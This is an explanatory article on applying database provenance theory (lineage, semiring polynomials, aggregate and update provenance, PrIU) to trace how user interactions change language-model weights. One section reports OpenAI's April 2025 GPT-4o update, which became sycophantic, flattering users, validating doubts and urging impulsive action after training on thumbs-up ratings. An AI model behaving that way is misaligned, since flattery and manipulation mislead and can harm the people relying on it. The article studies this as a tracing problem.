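# Tracing personalized model updates with database provenance

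## How user interactions change a model, and what it means to trace them

Data provenance is an account of where a piece of data came from and what steps produced it. Database researchers formalized this idea so that people could trace a query result to the stored rows behind it and see how the query combined them. A similar question now arises for language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, because some developers keep training them on what users say and do. A correction that someone types in the morning can become training data, and by evening everyone may be using a slightly different model. Explaining the updated model's behavior requires tracing it back to the user interactions that led to it.

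Here, an interaction means a single exchange between a user and a model, including any feedback on it, that may become training data. A personalized update is a change a developer makes to the model's weights based on interactions. The update may serve only one user or go into a model that many users share.

### Weights, gradients and checkpoints

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them, mostly arranged in rectangular tables (matrices). For each training example, the software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the example calls for. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight,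 how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving each weight a short way against its gradient lowers the loss. Raschka's *Parameter-Efficient LLM Finetuning With Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA)* gives the usual form of this change as the negative gradient times the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 2. A training example has input 1 and desired output 3. The squared-error loss is (2 − 3)² = 1, and its gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.2.

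Training usually averages the gradients over a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, and then updates the weights once. This update is called an optimizer step. Suppose the mini-batch also contains an example with input 1 and desired output 1.5. Its gradient is +1, the average is −0.5, and the weight ends at 2.05. Both examples affected the new weight, but nobody can tell from 2.05 alone what they were or that they pushed the weight in opposite directions. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so an example can affect later steps too.

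A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) describes fine-tuning models of about a billion weights in three stages, using benchmark tasks to represent a user's changing needs. Each checkpoint was the result of training the previous one on the new stage's data. Each stage had 500 examples and each optimizer step combined 16 of them, so about 31 steps separate one checkpoint from the next. The researchers reset the optimizer's running averages between stages, so the first stage's examples could influence the last checkpoint only through the weights.

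### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and what comes out is a second model as large as the first. In 2021 Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a cheaper method, Low-Rank Adaptation or LoRA. It freezes the original weights. Beside a chosen weight matrix W₀ it adds two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only those, so that the model computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

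Here r is the rank, the narrow dimension that B and A share, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's contribution. Paula and colleagues used a rank of 8 and an α of 16, so the product BA was multiplied by 2. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first optimizer step. This is convenient for tracing because the whole difference between the original model and the adapted one is in A and B.

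The size of an adapter is easy to work out. Let W₀ have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 65,536 numbers for the pair. A model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each needs 64 such pairs:

65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304

That is about 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB at 16 bits each. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 GB at the same precision. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a fine-tuned checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

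### Three routes from an interaction to the weights

Developers can pool feedback from many users to train one shared model. They may adjust every weight or train one adapter for everyone. Either way, each user's interactions can affect the responses every other user gets.

Small adapters make it practical to keep each user's updates separate instead. A LoRA adapter typically has less than 1% as many weights as the model it modifies. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a separate LoRA adapter on each user's history while keeping the base model frozen. The search for the source of a quirk in one user's model then narrows mostly to that user's history. Other users' data could also be the source, because the researchers fine-tuned the base model on such data before freezing it.

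A system can also personalize a model without training on the individual user's data. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes in a user's interactions and produces an adapter in a single pass, without computing a gradient from them. Its own weights come from training on other people's histories.

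Many assistants also keep notes or past conversations as text and add them to later prompts, which does not change the model's weights.

### The shared route at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has published a detailed account of the shared route. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its own coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

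Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns these into rewards, based on how users responded, and calculates an adjustment to all of the model's weights. The team then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of Composer in one day.

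Jackson and colleagues hurry because they want the data to be on-policy or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Training on an older model's interactions would be harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and progress shows only with large batches.

The volume of data and the frequency of updates both make tracing harder. For illustration, if an interaction runs to 5,000 tokens and an update cycle uses five billion, that interaction is a millionth of the data. By the time a user complains about an odd answer, the checkpoint that produced it may be several versions old, so the answer can't be traced further unless a log records which checkpoint produced each output.

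Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. With the improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, or waiting time, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller figures are. All three figures describe the update as a whole, and no one can divide them among the interactions that went into it.

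OpenAI had a worse experience with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

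OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the balance among them shapes the models' behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings likely made the shift toward sycophancy larger because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

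OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the model. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

With a perfect log of every rating in the training data, OpenAI could have confirmed that the ratings were used, but not how much of the flattery they caused, since the company's own explanation is that several changes combined. Measuring the ratings' effect would require training the model again without them and comparing the two versions, and OpenAI reports no such run.

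### The chain, and four questions about it

On the shared route and the per-user route alike, an interaction reaches a model's later behavior through the same links:

interaction → training record → update → checkpoint → output

A trace is a recorded chain across all of these links, none of which is one-to-one.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds training records from logs with three parts: the user's task with its context, the model's response, and the user's next message. The model can rarely train on that message directly, because it seldom contains a complete better answer or a score. Some developers reduce it to a reward or to a preference for one response over another. Li and colleagues first use a language model to split it into components. In their example, a user replies to an explanation with a factual correction, a length limit, a wish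 for a kitchen analogy and an unrelated request for a poem. Any valid answer to the original task must respect the correction and the limit, so these train an adapter that governs the model's default behavior. The analogy is an optional refinement and trains a separate adapter. The poem request trains nothing. A log that recorded only that the message was used would not show which components trained which adapter, or that one was left out.

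An update then combines the record with the rest of its mini-batch, and the same record may be used again if training makes several passes over the data. Each checkpoint builds on every update before it, so an interaction used once remains part of the history of all later versions. The model's output also depends on the prompt, including any saved text in it, and usually on a random choice among likely tokens. For example, on the Sunday before its rollback, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to soften the flattery while the faulty weights were still in use.

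People who ask where a model's behavior came from may be asking any of four questions. The simplest is whether a particular interaction was used in training at all. This is a factual question, and a complete list of the records in each mini-batch is enough to answer it. Database researchers call the set of inputs behind a result its lineage, which is the simplest form of provenance.

Explaining how an interaction entered the computation takes more than recording that it was used. A thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are both used, but they push the weights in opposite directions. An interaction may supply a reward, as it does for Composer. It may also be data that the model learns from more directly, as with Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained on a mix that included trillions of tokens of data from developers working with coding agents. A full explanation would also cover which other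 records shared the update and how much weight each one had.

The leave-one-out effect is the exact measure of what would differ without an interaction. It is the difference between the model as trained and the model trained without that one example. An example can be used in training and still have a leave-one-out effect of zero. In the one-weight model, suppose two users submit the same correction, with input 1 and desired output 3. Both gradients are −2, so the average is −2 and the weight moves to 2.2. If either correction is removed, the average is still −2 and the weight still moves to 2.2, so each correction has a leave-one-out effect of zero even though both were used. The weight would stay at 2 only if both were removed.

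Users can also affect which model is released in ways that a list of training data would not show. The people in OpenAI's A/B test helped decide which checkpoint hundreds of millions of others would get, whether or not their own conversations became training records.

A record that an interaction was used in training does not measure its effect on the model. Measuring the effect exactly requires retraining without that interaction, which is impractical to repeat a million times for a checkpoint that is out of date in five hours. Researchers instead use training-data attribution to estimate how much an example changed the model, but this estimate can be wrong even when the log is correct.

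Outsiders cannot easily check any of these answers, because the developer holds the logs, the weights and the data. They must rely on the companies' own accounts of Cursor's training cycle and OpenAI's April update. A user who is told that a certain conversation played no part in training has no obvious way to verify this. Publishing the training records would help that user, but it would also expose other people's conversations.

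## Why, where and how: the kinds of provenance in databases

A database query is a much simpler computation than a training run. For many queries, researchers can state exactly which inputs a result came from and how the query combined them. Their definitions of provenance are the starting point for tracing a training step.

A relational database keeps data in tables, and a query computes a new table from stored ones. Most queries rely on four operations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition. Projection keeps some of the columns and merges rows that become identical. Union combines two tables with the same columns. A join pairs each row of one table with the rows of another that have the same values in the shared columns.

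### One output row, four kinds of provenance

Suppose a developer keeps one table of conversations, with the checkpoint that served each one, and another of users' ratings. The symbols c₁ to r₄ are provenance tokens, each of which labels one row. They are unrelated to the text tokens that a language model reads.

| Token | Conversation | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 101 | v7 |
| c₂ | 102 | v7 |
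| c₃ | 103 | v8 |

| Token | Conversation | Turn | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 101 | 1 | down |
| r₂ | 101 | 4 | down |
| r₃ | 102 | 2 | down |
| r₄ | 103 | 1 | up |

A query joins the tables on the conversation number and then projects onto checkpoint and rating. Its result has two rows, (v7, down) and (v8, up). Three pairs of input rows lead to (v7, down), and each notion of provenance describes them differently:

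| Notion | Provenance of (v7, down) |
|---|---|
| Lineage | {c₁, c₂, r₁, r₂, r₃} |
| Why-provenance | {c₁, r₁}, {c₁, r₂}, {c₂, r₃} |
| How-provenance | c₁r₁ + c₁r₂ + c₂r₃ |
| Where-provenance | "v7" from the checkpoint cells of c₁ and c₂; "down" from the rating cells of r₁, r₂ and r₃ |

Cui, Widom and Wiener gave one of the first formal definitions of lineage in 2000. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates their definition, which covers one operation at a time. The lineage of an output row is the largest collection of input rows that meets two conditions. Running the operation on that collection must produce only that output row, and each of its rows must still produce some output when it is the only row kept from its table. For a query with several operations, one traces the result back through each operation, starting with the last, until only stored rows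 remain.

Lineage doesn't record which rows depend on each other. The set above contains both r₁ and r₃, but it doesn't show that either one, together with its conversation, would have been enough. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) addresses this with witnesses. A witness is any set of input rows that is enough to produce the output row. Any set that contains a witness is also a witness, including the whole database, so there can be exponentially many. Why-provenance keeps only the witnesses that the query's steps assemble. In the example there are three, and every other witness contains at least one of them.

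Where-provenance, from the same work, links each value in the output to the cells it was copied from. The query used the conversation numbers to match rows but copied nothing from them into the result, so they don't appear in the where-provenance. A value that a query computes, such as a total, has no source cell. The weights of a trained model are also computed, so where-provenance is of little use for tracing them.

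*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced how-provenance, a polynomial in the tokens in which multiplication represents joint use and addition represents alternative use. For the ratings query it carries the same information as why-provenance, but the two can differ when a query uses a row more than once. In one of the paper's examples, a query joins a table with itself, and two of its output rows have the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Both rows have the lineage {r, s}, but the first can come from r alone and the second from s alone, which matters if somebody stops trusting s. Why-provenance would also show that difference, but not that r alone produces the first row in two ways and is used twice in each.

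### Why the annotations are polynomials

Green and colleagues noticed that several kinds of annotated database, developed for different purposes, involved the same calculations. If each row carries a count of its copies, then projection and union add counts and a join multiplies them. If each row carries a condition that may be true or false, "or" takes the place of addition and "and" the place of multiplication. What these have in common is a commutative semiring, a set with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1. For all a, b and c in the set:

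- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and a + 0 = a
- a · b = b · a, (a · b) · c = a · (b · c), and a · 1 = a
- a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c
- a · 0 = 0

An absent row has the annotation 0, and a row that is present unconditionally has the annotation 1. There is no subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that these laws hold exactly when certain standard rules for rearranging queries hold, such as the rule that a join distributes over a union. A database can therefore use those rules to speed up a query without changing any annotations. The law a + a = a is deliberately omitted because it is false for counts.

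Polynomials over tokens, with whole-number coefficients, are the most general annotation of this kind. Two polynomials are equal only when the semiring laws make them equal, so they keep every distinction that another commutative semiring could make. If each token is assigned an element of any commutative semiring, exactly one homomorphism (a map that preserves +, ·, 0 and 1) extends the assignment to all polynomials. Green and colleagues showed that running a query on tokens and then evaluating the polynomials gives the same result as assigning the values first and then running the query, so a database can store one polynomial before anyone has decided what to use it for.

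The polynomial c₁r₁ + c₁r₂ + c₂r₃ can serve at least three purposes:

- **A yes/no answer.** Suppose r₃ is missing and every other row is present. The expression becomes (true and true) or (true and true) or (true and false), which is true, so the output row exists.
- **A count.** If each input row occurs once, ordinary arithmetic gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 derivations.
- **A cost.** Let + mean "take the smaller" and · mean ordinary addition. If fetching c₁, c₂, r₁, r₂ and r₃ costs 1, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the cheapest derivation costs min(1 + 4, 1 + 2, 5 + 1) = 3. The semiring's 0 is infinity here, since no budget can fetch an absent row, and its 1 is the number zero.

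Confidentiality works in a similar way. A join needs the higher of two clearances, while alternative derivations need only the lower.

Lineage and why-provenance can also be computed by evaluating the polynomial. For lineage, set union replaces both addition and multiplication, and a special value is added for absent rows. Cheney and colleagues proved that where-provenance can't come from any semiring. For example, a query might swap the names of columns A and B in a table whose only row has a 1 in each. The table looks the same afterwards, and every semiring gives the row the same annotation as before, but each 1 now comes from the other column.

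### Deleting an input by setting its token to zero

To see what a query would return without a given input row, one sets that row's token to 0. With c₁ = 0, the polynomial for (v7, down) becomes c₂r₃, so this output row remains, with one derivation instead of three. If r₃ is also 0, the polynomial is 0 and the output row disappears. Setting tokens to 0 is a homomorphism, so the outcome must match what the query would return on the smaller database, and there is no need to run the query again.

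For queries built from selection, projection, union and join, a record of how the inputs were used also gives the exact leave-one-out effect.

The reverse problem, finding which inputs to delete to remove a given output, is harder. Removing (v7, down) requires breaking all three derivations, and the smallest ways to do that are to delete c₁ and either c₂ or r₃. Cheney and colleagues recount that Buneman, Khanna and Tan later proved that finding the smallest such deletion is NP-hard for queries that combine joins with projections or unions, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

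### Sums and matrices

Training adds up numbers, which the four operations can't do. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) extended the theory to sums and other aggregates. In its example, a department has three employees with salaries of 20, 10 and 15 and tokens p₁, p₂ and p₃. The total is 45, but deleting one or two employees could make it 30, 35, 25, 20, 10 or 15. If the database kept a separate result row for each possibility, n employees could require 2ⁿ − 1 rows.

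Polynomials on rows also have a more basic weakness in that they can't handle aggregates such as maximums. Suppose a table holds the values 10 and 20, with tokens x and y, and a query returns the maximum. The answer is 10 only if y is absent. But making another token true can never turn a polynomial built with + and · from true to false, so no polynomial in x and y can correctly annotate the answer 10. Amsterdamer and colleagues used this argument to prove that annotations on rows alone can't handle maximums, and showed that minimums and sums fail as well.

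They attached tokens to the values instead. The department's total becomes

p₁ ⊗ 20 + p₂ ⊗ 10 + p₃ ⊗ 15

where ⊗ ties an annotation to a number. The expression has one term per employee, and it obeys laws much like those for multiplying vectors by scalars:

- (k + k′) ⊗ m = k ⊗ m + k′ ⊗ m
- k ⊗ (m + m′) = k ⊗ m + k ⊗ m′
- 0 ⊗ m = 0 and k ⊗ 0 = 0

Setting p₃ to 0 and the other tokens to 1 gives 30, the total without the third employee. If the three rows occur 2, 3 and 1 times, the total is 2 × 20 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 15 = 85. The same construction covers minimums, maximums and products, and an average is a sum divided by a count. The average gradient of a mini-batch therefore has this form, with gradients in place of salaries, and removing a record changes both the sum and the count.

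Some queries then compare a total with another number. The outcome is unknown until the tokens have values, so Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the whole comparison, for example [p₁ ⊗ 20 = p₂ ⊗ 10 + p₃ ⊗ 15], as a new token to evaluate later.

Matrix calculations also multiply annotated values by each other. Yan, Tannen and Ives, in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, built on the aggregate construction to annotate matrix data and carry the annotations through linear algebra, with matrix inversion and graph analysis as applications. PrIU, a later system for removing examples from regression models, draws on this work. In a product, tokens multiply with tokens and values with values. With single numbers in place of matrices,

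(p ⊗ 2 + q ⊗ 3)² = p² ⊗ 4 + pq ⊗ 12 + q² ⊗ 9

If both inputs are present, the value is 25, which is 5². If q is 0, the value is 4, which is 2². Almost half of the 25 comes from the middle term, which needs both inputs, so no simple split between p and q credits each input fairly.

### Updates and transactions

A query leaves the stored data unchanged, but an update overwrites data, so later operations can read only the new version. Training is like an update because every optimizer step overwrites the weights.

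Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch (2020), in *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries*, give tokens to updates as well as to rows. A hyperplane update inserts, deletes or modifies rows that it selects by comparing single columns with fixed values, such as every row whose category is "Sport". In one of their examples, a shop lists the same children's mountain bike under Sport and under Kids, in rows with tokens p₁ and p₃. An update, here with token u, changes the category to Bicycles in both. The new row has the annotation

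(p₁ + p₃) ·ₘ u

and the old rows have p₁ −ₘ u and p₃ −ₘ u. The subscript marks operations that belong to modifications. Setting u to 0 undoes the update. The new row's annotation becomes 0, and the old rows return to p₁ and p₃. Setting p₁ to 0 instead shows that the bike would still be under Bicycles if the Sport row had never existed.

A transaction is a sequence of operations that a database treats as one unit. Here, all the updates in a transaction share a token, so one can ask what would have happened if the whole transaction had failed. The approach handles only hyperplane updates, which can't compare two columns of the same row or use another query to choose rows.

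Arab (2019), in *Provenance for Transactional Updates*, put more emphasis on history. Arab's multi-version semirings, or MV-semirings, wrap each annotation in a record of the operation that produced the current version of the row. If transaction T₁ inserts a row with provenance x and T₂ later changes it, the annotation looks roughly like this, leaving out row identifiers and commits:

U[T₂, 8](I[T₁, 5](x))

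U stands for an update, I for an insertion, and 5 and 8 are version numbers. The expression, read from the inside out, gives the row's history, including the transaction responsible for each step. Removing the wrappers leaves an ordinary semiring annotation.

A database can compute these annotations later instead of building them as it runs. Many systems already keep an audit log of every statement and allow queries on past versions of the data. Arab's method, reenactment, uses both to replay a past transaction as a query that computes the provenance. It needs no change to the database software and slows transactions only moderately. It can also replay a history with one operation changed. One of Arab's cases replaces the shipping-fee rule that ran with a different one.

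Cheney and colleagues call this kind of approach lazy, because it computes provenance when someone asks for it. An eager system carries annotations through the original computation, which takes time and storage whether or not anyone looks at them. But a lazy system needs the source data, so if that data is gone, only eager annotations can help.

### Same result, different provenance

Most notions of provenance describe the query as somebody wrote it. Cheney and colleagues illustrate this with a table of three rows: (1, 2) with token t, (1, 3) with token t′, and (4, 2) with token t″. One query simply returns the table. Another joins the table with itself on the first column and then drops the extra column. Once duplicates are merged, both return the same three rows, but the provenance of (1, 2) differs:

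| Notion | Plain query | Self-join |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {t} | {t, t′} |
| Why-provenance | {t} | {t} and {t, t′} |
| How-provenance | t | t² + tt′ |

In the self-join, t′ takes part in producing the row, but deleting t′ leaves the row unchanged because the term t² remains. Whether a record lists an input as used can therefore depend on a choice the programmer made for convenience, so anyone checking the record also needs the program.

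The semiring laws don't prevent this, because the two queries are equivalent only if the database ignores duplicates. If it counts them, the self-join returns (1, 2) twice. Where-provenance depends even more on how a query is written. When a name appears in two matching columns, the query can copy it from either one, and the where-provenance depends on which column is used.

One remedy is to keep only minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness. Both queries then give {t}, and Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved that equivalent queries always have the same minimal witnesses. This loses detail, because {t} doesn't show whether t′ took part. Bourhis and colleagues avoid the problem for hyperplane updates by building the known equivalence rules into their algebra. In their algebra, two transactions get the same provenance on every database if and only if they have the same effect on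 every database.

### When one row keeps another out

The difference of two tables contains the rows of the first that are missing from the second. A developer might use it to remove the conversations of users who have opted out of training. Definitions differ on the provenance of a conversation that remains. By Cui, Widom and Wiener's definition, its lineage includes the entire opt-out list, since any entry might have excluded it. In Trio, a database system for uncertain data, the lineage is only that of the conversation itself. Neither definition helps much in finding which opt-out removed a conversation, because a removed row isn't in the result and has no annotation. Explaining absent rows is a separate topic, called why-not provenance.

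A common way to add difference to semirings is an operation called monus, written ⊖, which is subtraction that stops at zero. For counts, 5 ⊖ 3 = 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 = 0. Other proposals give different results even on simple cases. If negative counts are allowed, three copies minus five is −2. Amsterdamer and colleagues derived a version of difference from aggregates that removes a row entirely if the other table contains it, so five copies minus three is 0.

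Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* that any extension of semirings to difference must break some of the expected equivalence rules for some semirings. Researchers still use monus, which is one such extension. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) treats it as a pragmatic framework despite its limitations, and uses it to make comparisons between aggregates practical to implement.

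Subtracting gradients in a training step causes no problem, because the minus sign belongs to the value, as in p ⊗ (−0.2), and the laws for sums allow negative values. Problems arise when one record's presence excludes another, as with an opt-out list or a filter that discards near-duplicates.

### How large the expressions get

Provenance can outgrow the data it describes. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₁₀ + b₁₀) gives 1,024 products, although the factored form contains only 20 tokens. Some recursive queries derive a row in infinitely many ways, so Green and colleagues had to describe these derivations with infinite series instead of polynomials. For hyperplane updates, a straightforward method produces expressions that can grow exponentially with the number of updates, but Bourhis and colleagues found an equivalent form whose size grows linearly with the size of the transaction and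 the database.

Models are made of arrays of numbers, whose provenance is difficult to handle even without polynomials. Zhao and Krishnan (2024), in *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage*, point out that lineage for individual cells is hard to store even for the smallest datasets. Their compression method saves a lot of space when the links between input and output cells follow a simple spatial pattern, as when two arrays are added cell by cell. A step in which every output depends on every input is also regular, but its lineage is hardly informative.

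Another way to save space is to give up some precision. A provenance sketch divides a table into ranges and records only which ranges contain relevant rows. Li, Glavic and colleagues (2025), in *In-memory Incremental Maintenance of Provenance Sketches*, use the example of a query for computer brands with sales above $5,000. Only Apple qualifies, with two products priced at $1,199 and $3,875. The sketch records the price ranges containing those products, $1,001 to $1,500 and $1,501 to $10,000, so it also includes a $1,345 Dell laptop that didn't contribute to the answer. Sketches take up only hundreds of bytes, and for queries that pass a safety check, the recorded ranges are guaranteed to contain enough data to reproduce the result.

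Sketches can also go out of date. When the shop sells one more HP laptop, for $1,299, HP's total rises from $4,895 to $6,194 and HP joins the result. Two of the HP products behind that total are in the $601 to $1,000 range, which the old sketch doesn't include, so running the query with the old sketch would miss HP. A system called IMP computes how each change to the data affects the sketch, often several orders of magnitude faster than building a new one.

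## Carrying provenance through a training step

Provenance tokens can pass through training in much the same way as through a query, if the model is simple enough. Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, which makes the gradient x(wx − y). Training takes two steps, with one interaction in each:

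| Step | Interaction | Input x | Desired output y | Gradient | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | b | 2 | 2 | −3.2 | 0.52 |

To track the interactions, multiply each one's gradient by its token. For an interaction with token p, the new weight w′ is

w′ = w − 0.1p · x(wx − y) = (1 − 0.1px²) · w + 0.1pxy

If p is 1, this is an ordinary training step. If p is 0, the weight stays where it was, as though the step had never happened. The first step gives 0.2a, and the second gives

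(1 − 0.4b) · 0.2a + 0.4b = 0.2a + 0.4b − 0.08ab

With both tokens set to 1, the polynomial equals 0.52, the trained weight. Setting a to 0 gives 0.4, and setting b to 0 gives 0.2. These are exactly the weights produced by retraining without a and retraining without b, respectively.

The example simplifies the polynomial by treating tokens as idempotent, which means that a · a = a. The input and the desired output come from the same interaction, so a strict calculation would multiply that interaction's token by itself and produce a² and b². The simplification does not change the result when each token is 0 or 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

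### The joint term

On its own, b would raise the weight from 0 to 0.4. But a has already raised the weight to 0.2, so the model predicts 0.4 for b's input instead of 0. The error is 1.6 instead of 2, and b raises the weight by only 0.32. The term −0.08ab is the difference between 0.32 and 0.4.

This term belongs to neither interaction alone. The leave-one-out effect of a is 0.52 − 0.4 = 0.12, and that of b is 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.32. These effects sum to 0.44, not 0.52, because each includes the whole joint term.

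The joint term also depends on the order of training. If b comes first, the polynomial is 0.2a + 0.4b − 0.04ab and the final weight is 0.56. A polynomial therefore describes one run. It predicts the result of a replay, which reruns training on the recorded data in the recorded order, with or without a change. A developer who reshuffled the data before retraining could get a different result.

A third interaction, c, would multiply the whole expression by a factor containing c and then add a term of its own. The result could have seven terms, for a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. If each step uses a new interaction, n steps can produce a term for every non-empty set of interactions, or 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Paula and colleagues ran fine-tuning stages of about 31 steps each. Even with one weight and one interaction per step, 31 steps can produce 2,147,483,647 terms.

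The expression can stay in factored form, (1 − 0.4b) · 0.2a + 0.4b, which grows by only a fixed amount at each step. But evaluating it with a = 0 means repeating the steps, just as retraining does. The polynomial therefore saves work only if some of the arithmetic in each step can be done in advance.

### PrIU and its stored sums

Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, found a way to carry provenance through the training steps of linear and logistic regression. As far as they knew, nobody had used provenance to update a trained model's parameters before. They had in mind analysts who discover bad examples after training and want the model that would have resulted without them, and analysts who remove many different subsets in turn to learn how a model depends on its data. For the second group, even a modest time saving on each removal adds up.

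Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. Let example i have features xᵢ (a column of m numbers), label yᵢ and token pᵢ. For a mini-batch of B examples, the annotated step is

W′ = [(1 − ηλ)I − (2η/B) Σ pᵢ² ∗ xᵢxᵢᵀ] W + (2η/B) Σ pᵢ² ∗ xᵢyᵢ

W and W′ are the annotated weights before and after the step, η is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ shrinks the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. The matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ holds the product of every pair of features, and ∗ attaches a token to a matrix. The rules for multiplying these annotated matrices come from Yan and colleagues. Apart from the shrinking, this is the one-weight rule with more weights and examples.

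Removing an example complicates the average because it also reduces B, the number of examples averaged over. In the annotated version, B is a sum of tokens, and semirings have no division, so Wu and colleagues write the fraction only as notation. Once an analyst decides which tokens are 0, B becomes an ordinary whole number and the division is valid.

The two sums in the rule, Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and Σxᵢyᵢ, depend on the data and not on the weights. PrIU computes and stores both for every mini-batch during the original training. To remove examples, it subtracts their products from the stored sums and repeats the steps with the updated sums. If a and b had shared a single mini-batch, the stored sums would be 1² + 2² = 5 and 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. Removing a subtracts 1 and 2, which leaves 4 and 4, and reduces the count from 2 to 1. Removing one example from a mini-batch of 10,000 still takes one subtraction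 from each sum, while ordinary retraining would go through the other 9,999 examples.

The stored matrix has m² entries, where m is the number of features, so using it saves computation only when a mini-batch has many more than m examples. For other cases, PrIU compresses the matrix into its r most important components, which slightly reduces accuracy. PrIU-opt, a variant for models with few features, replaces the mini-batch steps with steps on the full dataset. It then breaks the matrix down into independent directions, so that each step only requires multiplying separate numbers.

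### Logistic regression and the limits of exactness

Logistic regression predicts a probability by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. Its training step therefore contains the function

f(z) = 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

which no finite combination of sums and products can reproduce. PrIU replaces the curve with a million short straight segments between z = −20 and z = 20, and treats it as flat beyond them. At each step of the original training, it records the slope and intercept of the segment that each example fell on. With those numbers fixed, the update is linear in the weights again and the same method of stored sums works.

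But the recorded segments come from a run that included every example. Removing some examples changes the weights, so the remaining examples might fall on other segments, while PrIU keeps using the old ones. Setting a token to 0 therefore only approximates retraining, even for one of the simplest nonlinear models. Wu and colleagues proved that the expected error is small when the segments are short and only a small fraction of the examples is removed.

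The polynomials have another weakness, which also affects linear regression. Training normally makes the weights converge to fixed values. Wu and colleagues say that an annotated expression converges only if the number attached to each product of tokens also converges, and they proved that these numbers can fail to converge even when the weights do.

Suppose the one-weight model trains on b alone for 20 steps. Each step multiplies what remains of the starting weight by 1 − 0.4b². With b = 1, the fraction left after 20 steps is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. But expanding (1 − 0.4b²)²⁰ gives coefficients of about −159 on b¹⁰ and +159 on b¹². These large terms cancel when b is 1, and they keep growing as training continues, even though the weight barely moves.

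Assuming idempotence (b² = b) fixes this by merging all the powers of b, which reduces the expression to about 1 − 0.99996b. Wu and colleagues proved that the expected value of the annotated weights converges under this assumption. However, the expression no longer records how many times an example took part in a product. Deletion doesn't require that number, but it was part of what made how-provenance more detailed than why-provenance.

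### How much PrIU saves

Wu and colleagues compared PrIU with retraining on the same mini-batches minus the removed examples. The results varied enormously:

| Data | Model | Speed compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Computer performance measurements, 18 features (1,518 in an extended version) | Linear regression | Up to about 100 times as fast |
| Forest cover, 54 features, mini-batches of 10,000 | Logistic regression | Up to about 23 times as fast |
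| Forest cover, mini-batches of 200 | Logistic regression | Up to about 6 times as fast |
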